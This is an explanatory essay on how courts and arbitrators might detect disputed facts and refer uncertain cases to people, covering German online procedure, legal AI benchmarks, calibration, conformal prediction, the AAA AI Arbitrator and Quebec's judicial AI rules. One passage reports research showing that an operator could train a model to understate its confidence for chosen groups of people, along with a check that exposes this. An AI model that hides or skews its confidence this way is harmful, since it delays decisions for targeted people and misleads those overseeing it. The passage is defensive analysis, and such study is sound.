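Most participants thought the document would be most useful in complicated cases with many disputed facts, such as building disputes in which the parties can go through the defects one at a time. The trial hardly tested this, because participants put 53 of the 78 cases they rated for complexity in the two lowest of five grades. This was partly because judges had picked easy cases to try out a new system.

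The findings rest mainly on 51 interviews. The researchers could not watch anyone use the software and saw few of the finished documents. Only 13 lawyers used it to plead in a real case. So there is decent evidence that lawyers can work with such a document, but very little on whether judges who use one overlook fewer disputes.

Althammer and colleagues recommended a further field trial under a special law, with the document compulsory from the start in cases where the parties must have lawyers. A party could apply to leave the field trial, and the court's decision could not be appealed. *Reallabor Basisdokument* (2024), a shorter account of the project by Althammer, Bauer and colleagues, recommends using the document only to help the judge write the statement of facts in the judgment, not to replace it. It leaves open whether the document shortens cases or leads more of them to settle.

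### The online civil procedure

Germany has since written part of the idea into law. Since 15 April 2026, local courts have been testing a new online procedure for money claims of up to 10,000 euros. *Digitalisation of German civil proceedings through the new online procedure*, an overview by the law firm Clifford Chance, lists 18 courts in ten states, including one court that will not join until January 2027. Six of the 18 are limiting the test to air passengers' claims.

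The garage would answer questions on a website, which would turn the answers into a statement of claim. The court would then send this by post to the customer, who could not insist on the ordinary procedure. Section 1126 of the Code of Civil Procedure is the most relevant provision for detecting disputes. Mielke (2025), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung*, explained it to parliament's legal affairs committee while it was still a bill. The court can order the defendant to set out the defence digitally opposite the claim, and can tell both parties to assign what they say to particular input fields.

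If the form had the right fields, the parties would do much of step 1 themselves. The garage would enter "yes" beside "agreed to extra work by telephone", and the customer would enter "no". But the law lets the developers decide how detailed the questions are and how much free text to allow. If the only question were whether there was a contract, both parties would answer "yes" and the form would not record their dispute about the call.

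Missing the parties' disagreement about the call could have serious consequences, because the court normally decides these cases without an oral hearing. It holds one, usually by video, if it needs to take evidence that way or if a party should speak in person. A judge who doesn't notice the disagreement has no reason to arrange a hearing where the parties could describe the call.

Few people seem to be using the procedure so far. The government had expected 7,000 to 18,000 cases a year, which Mielke put at about 1 to 2% of the local courts' caseload. She also pointed out that companies bring most claims in these courts and that lawyers file about 90% of them, whereas the procedure was meant mainly for private citizens. ntv's *Online-Klage ist bisher kaum Entlastung für die Justiz* (July 2026) reported that online claims had hardly relieved the courts, and Clifford Chance says the procedure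 has gained only "limited traction".

That could change now that the justice ministry has given lawyers their own entry point, which comes with machine-readable claims, according to *Zivilgerichtliches Online-Verfahren* (Schebitz, 2026). Mielke expected real savings only if firms that handle many similar claims used the system, and there were over 130,000 air passenger cases in 2024. But a machine-readable claim contains only the claimant's account. Private individuals without a lawyer may still answer on paper, and a person or a program then has to match the sentences of their letter to the fields of a form.

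### Finding disputes with language models

A language model could do this matching, and perhaps all the sorting. In 2024 Althammer and colleagues doubted that AI could turn a large amount of unordered text into a sensible comparison. The tools German courts were testing then only picked out recurring facts in mass litigation. Several judges already suspected that language models would make the shared document unnecessary. Models have improved so much since then that the doubt may well be out of date, but confirming this would require the right kind of test.

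Researchers often use finished judgments for such tests, because courts publish them in large numbers and each one comes with an answer to compare against. A recent example is Hu, Kong and colleagues' *ChJGBench* (2026), built from 3,462 Chinese judgments, of which 1,650 are civil. It works as follows:

1. The model under test receives the opening parts of a real judgment, including the court's findings of fact.
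2. It writes the missing parts, which are the court's reasoning and the ruling.
3. A language model lists the disputed issues in the generated text and in the real judgment.
4. An evaluator model compares every item on one list with every item on the other and labels how well they match.
5. A fixed formula turns the labels into a score that combines recall and precision.

The benchmark also measures whether the model cites the right statutes and orders the right payments, among other things. Taking these measures together, Hu and colleagues found that models generally did better on criminal cases than on civil and administrative cases, which remained a substantial challenge. Models trained for law had no consistent advantage over general ones.

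Even a perfect score for disputed issues would be weak evidence that a model could detect the dispute in the garage case. The test begins after the court has heard the evidence. If the garage had won, the findings would state that the customer agreed to the extra work by telephone, and the model would only have to reason from that finding. Hu and colleagues also define the disputed issues as the core legal questions in the case, so a model could do well by writing that the parties disagree about whether the customer must pay, which doesn't tell a judge which witness to call.

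Raw submissions are harder to compare than the accounts in a judgment. By the time it gives judgment, a court has usually asked the parties what they meant and dropped the points that don't matter. Suppose the customer writes: "Your man knew I only wanted the brakes done. I've had no proper car for three weeks and I'm not paying for that." A reader who knows the garage's account can see that he probably denies agreeing to more work, though he never mentions the call. He may also mean that the repair failed, or that it took too long. A model has to connect each remark with the assertion it answers, then decide whether it amounts to a denial and whether that denial matters.

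*DRAssist* (2025), by Sachin Pawar and colleagues, describes a system that comes closer to this task. It takes unstructured descriptions of disputes about car insurance and internet domain names and summarizes them, separating the facts, the points of disagreement and the arguments. Language models then judge which party is stronger overall, whether to accept each demand, and whether each argument is strong or weak. The summary would be a good file to hand to a human fact-finder. But whoever wrote the description already knew there was a dispute, while a referral system has to find out whether there is one. The system also resolves disagreements that a referral system would leave to a person.

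A pipeline for cases before a Polish appeal chamber checks each allegation separately and marks whether the available information is enough to decide it. This could catch cases that a search for contradictions would miss. If the customer says only that the bill is too high, his letter doesn't contradict the garage's account of the call, but a careful reader would see that something is missing. The mark doesn't show why an allegation can't be decided, however. The parties may have given incompatible accounts, or one of them may have forgotten to attach an invoice, which a clerk can request. The mark may also be wrong, because a model can detect that two accounts conflict, accept one of them anyway, and mark the allegation as ready to decide.

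A judge who gets a list of disputes from a model will also want to know what each entry is based on. The system could link each entry to the relevant sentences in the two submissions, as the shared document does by its layout. The judge could then check the entries quickly, and the parties could correct them. But somebody would still have to read the submissions to find any disputes the model left out.

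### From test scores to missed disputes

A single score for finding disputed issues can hide very different numbers of missed disputes. The usual measure, called F1, combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). Suppose two detectors both score 0.80, and a court uses each of them on the 1,000 claims from the earlier example, 200 of which involve a disputed material fact:

| | Recall | Precision | Missed disputes | Needless referrals |
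|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.95 | 0.69 | 10 | About 85 |
| Detector B | 0.69 | 0.95 | 62 | About 7 |

The two detectors would tie on a benchmark that reports only the combined score. A court that cares most about missed disputes should choose detector A, but it needs to know each detector's recall to do so.

*ChJGBench* uses a softened version of F1 that gives partial credit for similar meaning. That is reasonable for judging prose, but a model could earn some credit for the vague "the parties disagree about the price" when the correct answer is "the parties disagree about whether the customer agreed to the extra work". The benchmark also treats the real judgment as the correct answer. If the judge overlooked a dispute, as the appeals court did in *Tolan v. Cotton*, a model that found it would lose points.

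Missing a disputed fact matters more when the system refers individual questions than when it refers whole cases. Suppose a case has three disputed material facts and the system finds each of them 90% of the time, independently of the others. If finding one is enough to send the whole case to a judge, the system fails only when it misses all three, which happens once in a thousand cases. If it refers only the questions it has found and decides the rest, then in 27% of such cases it will settle at least one disputed fact that it should have referred.

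In practice the errors would not be independent. A customer who is vague about the call will probably be vague about the repair too, so a system that misses one of his denials is more likely to miss the other. The risk is greatest for people who write without a lawyer. To measure it, a court would need a sample of real letters and forms rather than finished judgments or well-drafted pleadings. The sample would have to include some that the system had classed as undisputed, and the court would need people to ask the senders what they disagreed with. Until a court has measured the risk, it is safer to refer the whole case as soon as the system finds one material dispute, and to give the judge the list of disputed facts as a starting point.

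## Referring a case when the system's confidence is low

Many machine-learning researchers would let a program decide the cases in which it is reliably right and refer the rest, an approach they call selective prediction. It relies on the program's answer, whereas objections and comparisons of accounts depend on what the parties say. The program assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the highest is its confidence. If the court has set a threshold of 90% and the program gives a 93% probability that the garage's customer owes the money, the order goes out.

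A confidence threshold can catch cases in which nobody has complained. For example, an odd invoice may lower the program's confidence even if the customer never replies. But confidence estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and it can be high even when the parties contradict each other. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a paper on language models that judge evidence, points out that a rule using confidence alone misses such a conflict if it doesn't show in the model's confidence.

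### The cost rule

The basic rule for when a system should decline to answer comes from C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis on models that can decline to answer, sets it out in modern terms. A right answer carries no penalty, a wrong one carries a penalty of 1, and declining carries a fixed penalty c. If the most likely answer has probability p, the average penalty for giving it is 1 − p. The system should therefore answer when 1 − p is at most c, and otherwise decline.

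Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, a study by an author at the legal AI company JudicialMind, applies the same reasoning to legal work. Let R be the cost of having a person review a case and E the cost of a wrong decision. An automatic decision costs (1 − p) × E on average, and a review costs R. The system should decide automatically when

1 − p ≤ R / E

Suppose a review costs R = 200 euros and a wrong decision costs E = 2,000 euros, including the harm to the party who wrongly loses. R / E is then 0.1, so the system needs a confidence of at least 90% to decide without a review. An automatic decision costs an average of 100 euros at 95% confidence, half the price of a review, and 400 euros at 80%.

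The threshold can differ between outcomes. If the garage could correct a wrong dismissal for 800 euros, the system could dismiss claims at 75% confidence but would still need 90% to order payment.

*GLiDE* (2026), which describes a small, fast decision model, gives the two standard measures of such a policy:

- Coverage = cases decided automatically ÷ all cases
- Selective risk = cases decided automatically and wrongly ÷ cases decided automatically

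Suppose a court tries its program on 1,000 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows:

| Threshold | Decided automatically | Wrong among these | Coverage | Selective risk | Cost of reviews and errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 8 | 40% | 2% | 136,000 |
| 90% | 600 | 24 | 60% | 4% | 128,000 |
| 80% | 800 | 54 | 80% | 6.75% | 148,000 |
| None | 1,000 | 124 | 100% | 12.4% | 248,000 |

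The 90% threshold is the cheapest, as the rule predicts. Lowering it to 80% would save 40,000 euros on 200 reviews but add 30 wrong decisions, which would cost 60,000 euros. Having people review every case would cost 200,000 euros.

These totals are correct only if reviewers make no mistakes. If they get 5% of the referred cases wrong, each review costs on average 300 euros (200 plus 5% of 2,000), and the threshold falls to 85%.

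Finding the right numbers to put in is harder. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, a study of legal research tools, could cite no measured figure for how the harm of a wrong citation compares with that of a needless check. The harm of a wrong payment order is surely harder to measure, since 1,800 euros matters far more to some customers than to others. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using a tool, not the vendor, should choose how cautious the tool is. For the same reason, a court should set its own threshold and be able to defend it.

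### Calibration

The cost rule works only if the program is calibrated, meaning that when it gives a confidence of 90%, it is right 90% of the time. To check this, a court can group past cases by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If the program was right in only 75 of 100 cases to which it gave 90%, each automatic decision in that group cost 500 euros on average, and the court would have done better to pay for reviews.

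Researchers often summarise the result as the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group. If a group of 600 cases has a gap of 15 percentage points and a group of 400 has a gap of 2, the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.10.

A system can prompt a language model to rate its confidence in an answer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of their answers were correct. They were most overconfident on hard tasks, including logic problems from the American law school admission test, and underconfident on the easiest ones. This is a problem for a referral system, which most needs to refer the hard cases.

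Better models may have less of this problem. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105, but five of the 15 did worse than the guesser. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation.

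ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. This is a weak finding, because the most accurate model was one of the two that scored 0.103, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The questions were also puzzles, arithmetic and word recall. A court would have to repeat the test on its own kind of case.

Engineers can correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which takes little computation. A neural network computes a raw score for each outcome and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a number T before the conversion, and engineers choose T by checking past cases. With raw scores of 4 and 1, the network's confidence is 95% without scaling and 82% with T = 2.

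But Rabanser shows that this kind of correction can't fix a bad ranking. Suppose the program gives 95% confidence to claims with padded invoices and 85% to honest ones. Scaling lowers both figures, but the padded claims still score higher, so any threshold that lets the honest claims through also lets the padded ones through.

A system that reports too little confidence can also do harm. Rabanser found that a dishonest operator could train a model to report low confidence for chosen groups of people while keeping its overall accuracy high. Those people would wait for a human decision while everyone else got a quick answer. A calibration check on the affected group can expose this, because the model would be right more often than its reported confidence implies.

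A program may also be confident even when the right answer isn't among its options. Demir tested this with 5,314 questions that ask which legal ruling a US court was citing a case for. In 1,670 of them, the right ruling wasn't listed, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six generative language models picked a ruling in 38–86% of these 1,670 questions. The most cautious model in the study, Jev, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It picked a ruling in 30% of the same questions, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the questions that listed the right ruling.

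Demir's questions concern legal authority, but a program for repair bills could fail in the same way. If its only options were 1,800 euros and 600 euros, it would have to return one of them even when the repair had failed and the customer owed nothing.

Demir also tried accepting the strongest generative model's answer only when a second model agreed. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a wrong citation is counted as ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the same ratio as in the garage example, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half the questions to a person.

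### Conformal prediction

Calibration describes how a program has done on past cases. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee about new ones, under certain conditions. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). As *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains, it usually works as a wrapper around a finished model, and it returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. A court that wanted the set to contain the right outcome at least 90% of the time could proceed as follows:

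1. It sets aside 99 decided claims that engineers did not use to build the program. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each one, it notes the probability that the program gave to the correct outcome and subtracts this from 1. The result is high when the program did badly.
3. It sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest. The general formula is (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases. Suppose this value is 0.70.
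4. For a new claim, it keeps every outcome whose own result is 0.70 or less, which means every outcome to which the program gives at least 30%.
5. If one outcome remains, the system decides the claim. If two remain, it refers the claim to a person.

If the program assigns a probability of 85% to "owes" and 15% to "doesn't owe", only "owes" remains and the order goes out. If it assigns 60% and 40%, both answers remain and a judge takes over.

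The guarantee holds even if the program is badly calibrated, though a bad program will produce many two-outcome sets. The guarantee does require the new claim and the 99 calibration cases to be exchangeable, which in practice means the new claim could as easily have been one of the 99.

The 90% guarantee also covers less than a court may think, because it is an average over all claims, including the referred ones, and a set that contains both outcomes can't be wrong. Suppose a court asks for 95% and the system produces two-outcome sets for 700 of 1,000 claims. The system may still get 50 sets wrong, all of them among the 300 claims that it decides automatically. Its selective risk could then be 17%, even though the guarantee has held.

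A court that wants to limit errors among automatic decisions should therefore test their error rate directly. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does this for a model that checks answers. If the model's first verdict is too uncertain, the system retrieves more evidence and tries again. If the second verdict is also too uncertain, it abstains. The system uses calibration cases to choose both uncertainty thresholds so that it accepts as many verdicts as possible while keeping a statistical upper limit on their error rate below a set maximum. A court could likewise ask the garage for a missing document before referring the case to a judge.

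If a court checks m automatic decisions and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/m). For 25 cases, this limit is 11%. The court needs 59 error-free cases to bring the limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

Conformal prediction also assumes that each case has one correct answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) warns that the guarantee may fail when there isn't one, as when reviewers legitimately give the same paper different scores. The telephone call either took place or didn't, but the court's records contain only what a judge found. If two judges could reasonably have found differently, the guarantee is about agreement with the judge who heard the case.

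The sets could also go into the handover file, so the judge can see which outcomes the program left open. It isn't clear how much this would help. Hullman, Wu and colleagues found in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) that researchers still lack a clear account of how such sets affect people's decisions, compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

### Learning to defer

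Learning to defer does not assume, as a fixed threshold does, that every reviewer is equally good at every case. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Madras and colleagues introduced the method by including the human's decisions in the loss that the system is trained to minimise. Later versions choose among several people, so a court could have a clerk handle a missing invoice and a judge handle a contested telephone call.

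In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) give the ideal rule, which is to refer a case when the human's chance of being right on it is greater than the program's confidence. If the program has 70% confidence and judges get such cases right 60% of the time, referral makes errors more likely. If reviews cost money, the human's chance of being right must exceed the program's confidence by more than R / E. With the costs used above, a judge who is right 95% of the time should get the cases in which the program's confidence is below 85%, the same threshold as before.

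The rule becomes harder to follow when the human has information that the system lacks. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the system can then estimate only the human's average accuracy across cases that look the same to it, and that this generally leads to avoidable errors. Suppose the system is right in 80% of disputes over telephone calls. In half of them, the judge finds a convincing witness and is right 98% of the time. In the other half, the judge finds none and is right 60% of the time. The judge's average is 79%, so the system never refers these disputes and stays at 80%. If it could distinguish the two halves, it would refer the first and decide the second, and 89% of the decisions would be right.

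This is a serious problem when facts are disputed, because a hearing is meant to bring out information that isn't in the file. The program has no data on what the mechanic will say under questioning. It might learn that claims naming a witness are worth referring, but only if someone asked for the witness's name.

To learn how often judges are right, engineers need cases in which they know both the judge's finding and the truth. For an unrecorded call, they usually have only the finding. If they treat the finding as the truth, judges will appear to be right 100% of the time, and the system will overestimate the value of every referral.

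It may be better to ask the human for a missing fact than to hand over the whole decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example where the program sees one relevant fact and the expert sees another. Each alone is right half the time, so no way of dividing the cases between them does better than that. A program that asks the expert for the missing fact and combines it with its own is right more often. Similarly, a judge could decide only whether the customer agreed on the telephone, and the program could then work out what he owes.

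### Tests on European Court of Human Rights cases

Two studies have tried selective prediction on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which decides complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Both use the same public collection of about 11,000 cases, and both give the program facts that the court had already found.

Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) describe *The Craft of Selective Prediction* as the first systematic study of selective prediction in legal language processing. Their programs had to identify which of 14 articles of the Convention the applicant said the state had violated, and which the court found it had violated. They trained the programs on cases from 2001 to 2016 and tested them on cases from 2017 to 2019. For each task, they compared 80 combinations of five language models, four training methods and four confidence measures.

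The simplest measure takes the highest probability from a single run of the model. The other three, which did consistently better, run the model ten times, switching off a random part of the network each time, and combine the results. Santosh and colleagues compared the combinations by the area under a curve that plots selective risk against coverage, where lower is better. For their largest model, trained in the ordinary way to find violations, the area fell from 22.8 with a single run to 10.3 with a measure of how far the ten runs disagreed.

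It also helped to penalise the model during training whenever it gave a wrong answer more confidence than a right one. Training on varied legal texts improved the confidence measures, but training heavily on this court's own judgments made them worse, perhaps because the models picked up accidental patterns.

In 2024, Santosh and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but often overconfident, whereas ffrench-Constant and colleagues later found that larger models had better Brier scores. The newer result is probably the better guide to what a court would buy today, because the 2024 models were small by current standards. Santosh and colleagues also compared methods without setting a threshold or guaranteeing an error rate, and they do not propose using such programs in courts.

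Saka's study comes closer to a working referral system. It uses the collection's 1,000 test cases, and its only question is whether the court found at least one violation, which it did in 89.8% of them. Saka ran two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on a sample of 200 cases, half with a violation and half without. The models gave each case an overall probability and each paragraph of the facts its own score. For comparison, Saka trained a simple program that only counts words and short phrases.

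Saka wanted to test the popular idea that a system predicts better if it treats each paragraph as a piece of evidence and combines the paragraphs' scores mathematically. The usual measure of prediction is the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen case with a violation above a randomly chosen case without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
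|---|---|---|
| Ranking, model's own probability | 0.830 | 0.851 |
| Ranking, fused paragraph scores | 0.816 | 0.783 |
| Calibration error, model's own probability | 0.158 | 0.205 |
| Calibration error, fused paragraph scores | 0.457 | 0.463 |

Fusion did not improve the ranking and more than doubled the calibration error. The word-counting program scored 0.831 with fusion and 0.837 with a plain average, so the frontier models had no clear advantage over it on this task.

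One of Saka's examples shows how the fusion formula can treat evidence for a violation as evidence against one. A man wanted a court to recognise him as a child's father, and the domestic courts rejected his claim as too late without weighing his reasons. The European Court found a violation. Opus gave the case's nine paragraphs scores between 0.56 and 0.97 and the whole case 0.70. The fusion formula starts from the base rate of 89.8% and multiplies the odds up or down for each paragraph, depending on whether its score is above or below that rate. It therefore counts a paragraph with a score of 0.70 as evidence against a violation, even though that score leans towards one. The fused probability of a violation was 0.121, whereas a plain average gave 0.791.

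The formula also treats the paragraphs as independent, although several may describe the same event. The errors accumulate in long files. Without a correction, the formula gave 96% of cases a probability of 0.000. Roughly three quarters of the high-confidence answers from a second method, Dempster–Shafer fusion, were wrong, and Saka removed it.

Saka then built a tuned system that damps the fused scores, recalibrates them, and sets a separate threshold for each outcome. It chooses the thresholds with the kind of upper limit described above. Saka tested it on 200 random splits of the 1,000 cases, using half for calibration and half for testing each time, and compared it with an untuned conformal system. With a target of 95%, the results were:

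| | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Decided automatically | 29.1% | 14.0% |
| Accuracy among these | 85.9% | 96.8% |
| Wrong and unreviewed, as a share of all cases | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| Would-be errors caught by referral | 72.1% | 96.3% |

The untuned system shows the weakness of the conformal guarantee. It aimed for 95%, but one in seven of its automatic decisions was wrong.

The tuned system caught 96.3% of the errors, but it referred 86% of the cases. Referring that many cases at random would have caught about 86% of the errors, so the system's selection of cases added about 10 percentage points. The untuned system referred 71% of the cases and caught 72% of the errors, which is hardly better than chance. Accuracy should also be compared with the 89.8% that a program would achieve by answering "violation" in every case.

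If a review costs 200 euros and a wrong decision costs 2,000, the tuned system would cost about 182,000 euros per 1,000 cases, compared with 200,000 for having people review them all. The saving is modest, but it might be larger with a model that reads the cases better. The frontier models scored only the balanced 200 cases, so the tuned results for all 1,000 must come from the word-counting program.

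The results for the frontier models support fusion less than Saka suggests. In the balanced sample, a conformal system using Opus's own probability decided 51% of cases and caught 69% of would-be errors. Using fused scores without Dempster–Shafer, it decided 21% and caught 87%. Saka treats this as a gain in safety, but the fused system let fewer errors through because it decided far fewer cases. The figures imply that the error rate among automatic decisions rose from about 14% to about 22%.

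### Rare outcomes and new kinds of case

The tuned system was supposed to keep errors below 5% for each outcome separately, with at most a 5% chance of failing. It failed in 1.5% of the random splits for violations and in 46% for cases without a violation.

The reason is that only 102 of the 1,000 cases ended without a violation, so half of the collection contains about 51. Showing an error rate below 5% takes at least 59 such cases, even if the system gets them all right. A system that applied the limit strictly would usually have to refer every case where it predicted no violation. Saka recommends collecting more calibration cases or accepting a less demanding target for the rarer outcome.

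The same shortage would arise with payment claims. If 95% of claims are good, a calibration set of 1,000 contains only 50 that should fail, and these are the ones in which a wrong order makes somebody pay money he doesn't owe. A single accuracy figure could obscure these errors, because a program that ordered payment every time would be 95% accurate but wrong about every customer with a good defence.

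More data will not help if new cases differ from the old ones. Suppose a chain of garages starts adding unauthorised work to its invoices, which look the same as before. The program learned from years in which 98% of such invoices were sound, so it still reports 98% confidence, even if one in ten now includes unauthorised work. Its selective risk on these claims would then have risen from 2% to 10%. A new statute or a redesigned claim form could have a similar effect. Rabanser notes that a system in this position may refer far too many cases or decide ones it should have referred.

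Saka's results don't show whether the guarantee would hold if the cases changed, because the calibration and test cases came from the same pool. Santosh and colleagues tested on later cases than they trained on, which is closer to what a court would face, but they offered no such guarantee to test.

To notice such a change, a court would need the same kind of check as for missed disputes, using a random sample of the claims that the system would have decided alone. A judge would have to decide these claims without seeing the system's answers. To show an error rate below 1%, the court would need at least 299 claims without a system error, and it would have to repeat the check whenever the claims changed.

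## Keeping all contested fact-finding with people

Systems that rely on objections, comparisons of accounts or confidence scores have to detect the dispute in each case, and each method can fail. The customer may never reply, his letter may be too vague to compare with the invoice, or the program may give a wrong answer a high confidence score. Some courts and arbitration bodies therefore rely on a rule, set in advance, that people decide the facts whether or not a detector flags a dispute.

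A rule that people decide every contested fact still requires somebody to identify which facts the parties contest. A workable rule has to avoid that step. It can limit automation to types of case that a clerk can recognise at filing and that seldom depend on testimony, or it can bar machines from assessing evidence in any case, contested or not.

Assigning claims to judges by type of case still produces both kinds of error. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 claims have a disputed material fact. Suppose judges keep every claim that rests on a spoken agreement, and that 150 of these 300 claims are disputed. The rule then leaves the other 50 disputed claims with the program and sends judges 150 claims they didn't need to see. But a court can publish such a rule, the parties can check whether it covers them, and a badly calibrated program can't change which claims it covers.

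### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit body that administers private arbitrations, opened its AI Arbitrator to construction disputes in November 2025. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025), a law firm's briefing, calls it the first tool that a major arbitral institution has used to generate awards, and reports that the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. The AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in the version that took effect on 18 February 2026, and the AAA's current web page on the *AI Arbitrator* describe the procedure:

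1. Consent. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the fee, and a dispute that the parties had already agreed to bring to the AAA goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. Submissions. The parties take turns to upload written statements, evidence and legal authorities, with ten business days for each turn.
3. Summaries. The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and law, and builds a timeline. The parties check these and comment.
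4. Analysis. The AI summarises and analyses the key issues, and a human arbitrator edits the summaries and comments on the analysis. The AI then drafts an award with brief reasons.
5. Award. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites any part of the draft and signs it.

Without extensions or a counterclaim, the deadlines add up to nine weeks, plus the time for the parties' comments. There is no hearing. The AI selects the arbitrator from the AAA's list, though a party can object on grounds such as bias.

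The AAA's *AI Arbitration Explained*, published in July 2026, describes cases that are complex, or that need oral argument and witnesses, as "not appropriate" for this process. The rules contain no test for identifying such cases. Under rule R-10, a case leaves the platform if both parties agree, if it involves more than two parties, or if the AAA determines that it does not fit. The rule doesn't mention disputed facts or credibility. If the garage's customer agreed to the process and then realised that the case depended on whether the mechanic was telling the truth, he would have to persuade either the garage or the AAA to let it leave the platform. The arbitrator could not easily help him. Another rule lets the arbitrator deal with situations that the rules don't cover, but the arbitrator may consider only the parties' submissions.

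The range of cases the tool accepts has also grown. At launch, the AAA said in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) that it planned to add more industries, case types and higher-value claims. In mid-July 2026 the tool still covered only construction, but it now also takes two-party commercial cases that are decided on documents alone. Construction firms tend to produce many documents, such as invoices, change orders and site records. Commercial disputes vary much more, so the documents-only condition matters more for them.

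### Disputed facts in documents-only cases

Cases that turn on witness credibility can still meet this condition, although Mayer Brown reports that it "eliminates any cases that turn on questions of witness testimony or credibility". The mechanic can sign a statement that the customer agreed to the extra 1,200 euros by telephone, and the customer can sign one that he did not. Both statements are documents, and they contradict each other just as the two men's testimony would in a courtroom, but nobody can question either man.

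Three weeks before the launch, the AAA referred in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 2025) to cases without live witnesses "or complex factual issues". The second condition would not exclude the garage case either, because whether one telephone call took place is a simple question, though hard to answer from documents. The arbitrator might fall back on the burden of proof and reject the 1,200 euros, or prefer the mechanic's statement because it fits the invoice.

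Consent is a better safeguard. A party who needs to cross-examine the other side's witness can refuse the process, and a party with a good lawyer probably will. Consent protects people less if they give it in a contract before they know what the dispute will be about. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), another law firm's briefing, explains that the process allows this.

The parties can catch some missed disputes by checking the summaries. If the AI wrote that the customer accepted the whole invoice, he could correct it. But the parties see neither the analysis of the key issues nor the draft award. Even if the summary correctly records the customer's denial, the draft award might include a finding that he agreed on the telephone, based on the mechanic's more detailed account. He would first learn of this finding from the signed award, when the arbitrator can correct only clerical,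 typographical and calculation errors. Schwartz's proposed agentic referee for discovery disputes would show both sides its draft and let them object to any part of it.

The platform marks areas of dispute for the arbitrator and flags gaps where a party has submitted nothing or too little, according to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* (2026) update for January. These marks guide the arbitrator's reading and don't send the case anywhere else. They can also be wrong. The known faults listed in the AAA's *Release Notes* of July 2026 include an overview page that sometimes reports that the claimant submitted no position statement when it did, and an analysis of key issues that sometimes fails to appear. The software now requires arbitrators to finish their comments on the key issues before moving on to the sums awarded, after the AAA fixed a fault that had let them skip ahead.

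So the AI Arbitrator makes the first finding of fact, and a person makes the final one. How much this matters depends on what arbitrators do with the drafts. The AAA advertises 20–25% faster decisions and savings of 35–45%, but it gave nearly the same figures in October 2025, from early testing, before the tool was open to the public. According to Quinn Emanuel, the tool had not yet produced an award by March 2026. *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) found that many lawyers were reluctant to be the first to try it.

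A more useful measure for disputed facts would be how often arbitrators change a draft's findings, counted separately for cases where the parties' statements conflict. A low rate could mean either that the drafts are good or that arbitrators accept them too readily.

### Quebec's ban on assessing evidence

Quebec's courts went further after the newspaper *La Presse* reported in March 2026 that a judge's decision cited cases that did not exist. The province's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Quebec and municipal courts adopted joint guidelines on judges' use of generative AI. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, a Canadian lawyer's account, summarises the guidelines (Lee, 2026).

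Judges may use the tools to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, do administrative work, and find information within a specified set of sources. They may not use the tools to reason about the law, characterise or analyse facts, assess evidence or credibility, decide the outcome, or draft the reasons. A judge who is in doubt should not use the tool.

This rule needs no detector, because it applies whether or not the parties disagree. It also rules out some of the detectors described earlier. A Quebec judge with 300 pages of submissions could presumably use a program to find every passage that mentions the telephone call. But asking the program whether the customer denies the call seems to count as analysing facts, and asking it to list the material disputes almost certainly does. The judge must find the disputes by reading, and will sometimes miss one that a program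 would have caught.

The ban is also hard to enforce. Judges do not have to disclose that they used AI, and as Lee points out, the only reliable sign of it is a false citation. A judge who asked a chatbot which witness was more believable and then wrote up the answer in their own words would not produce a false citation.

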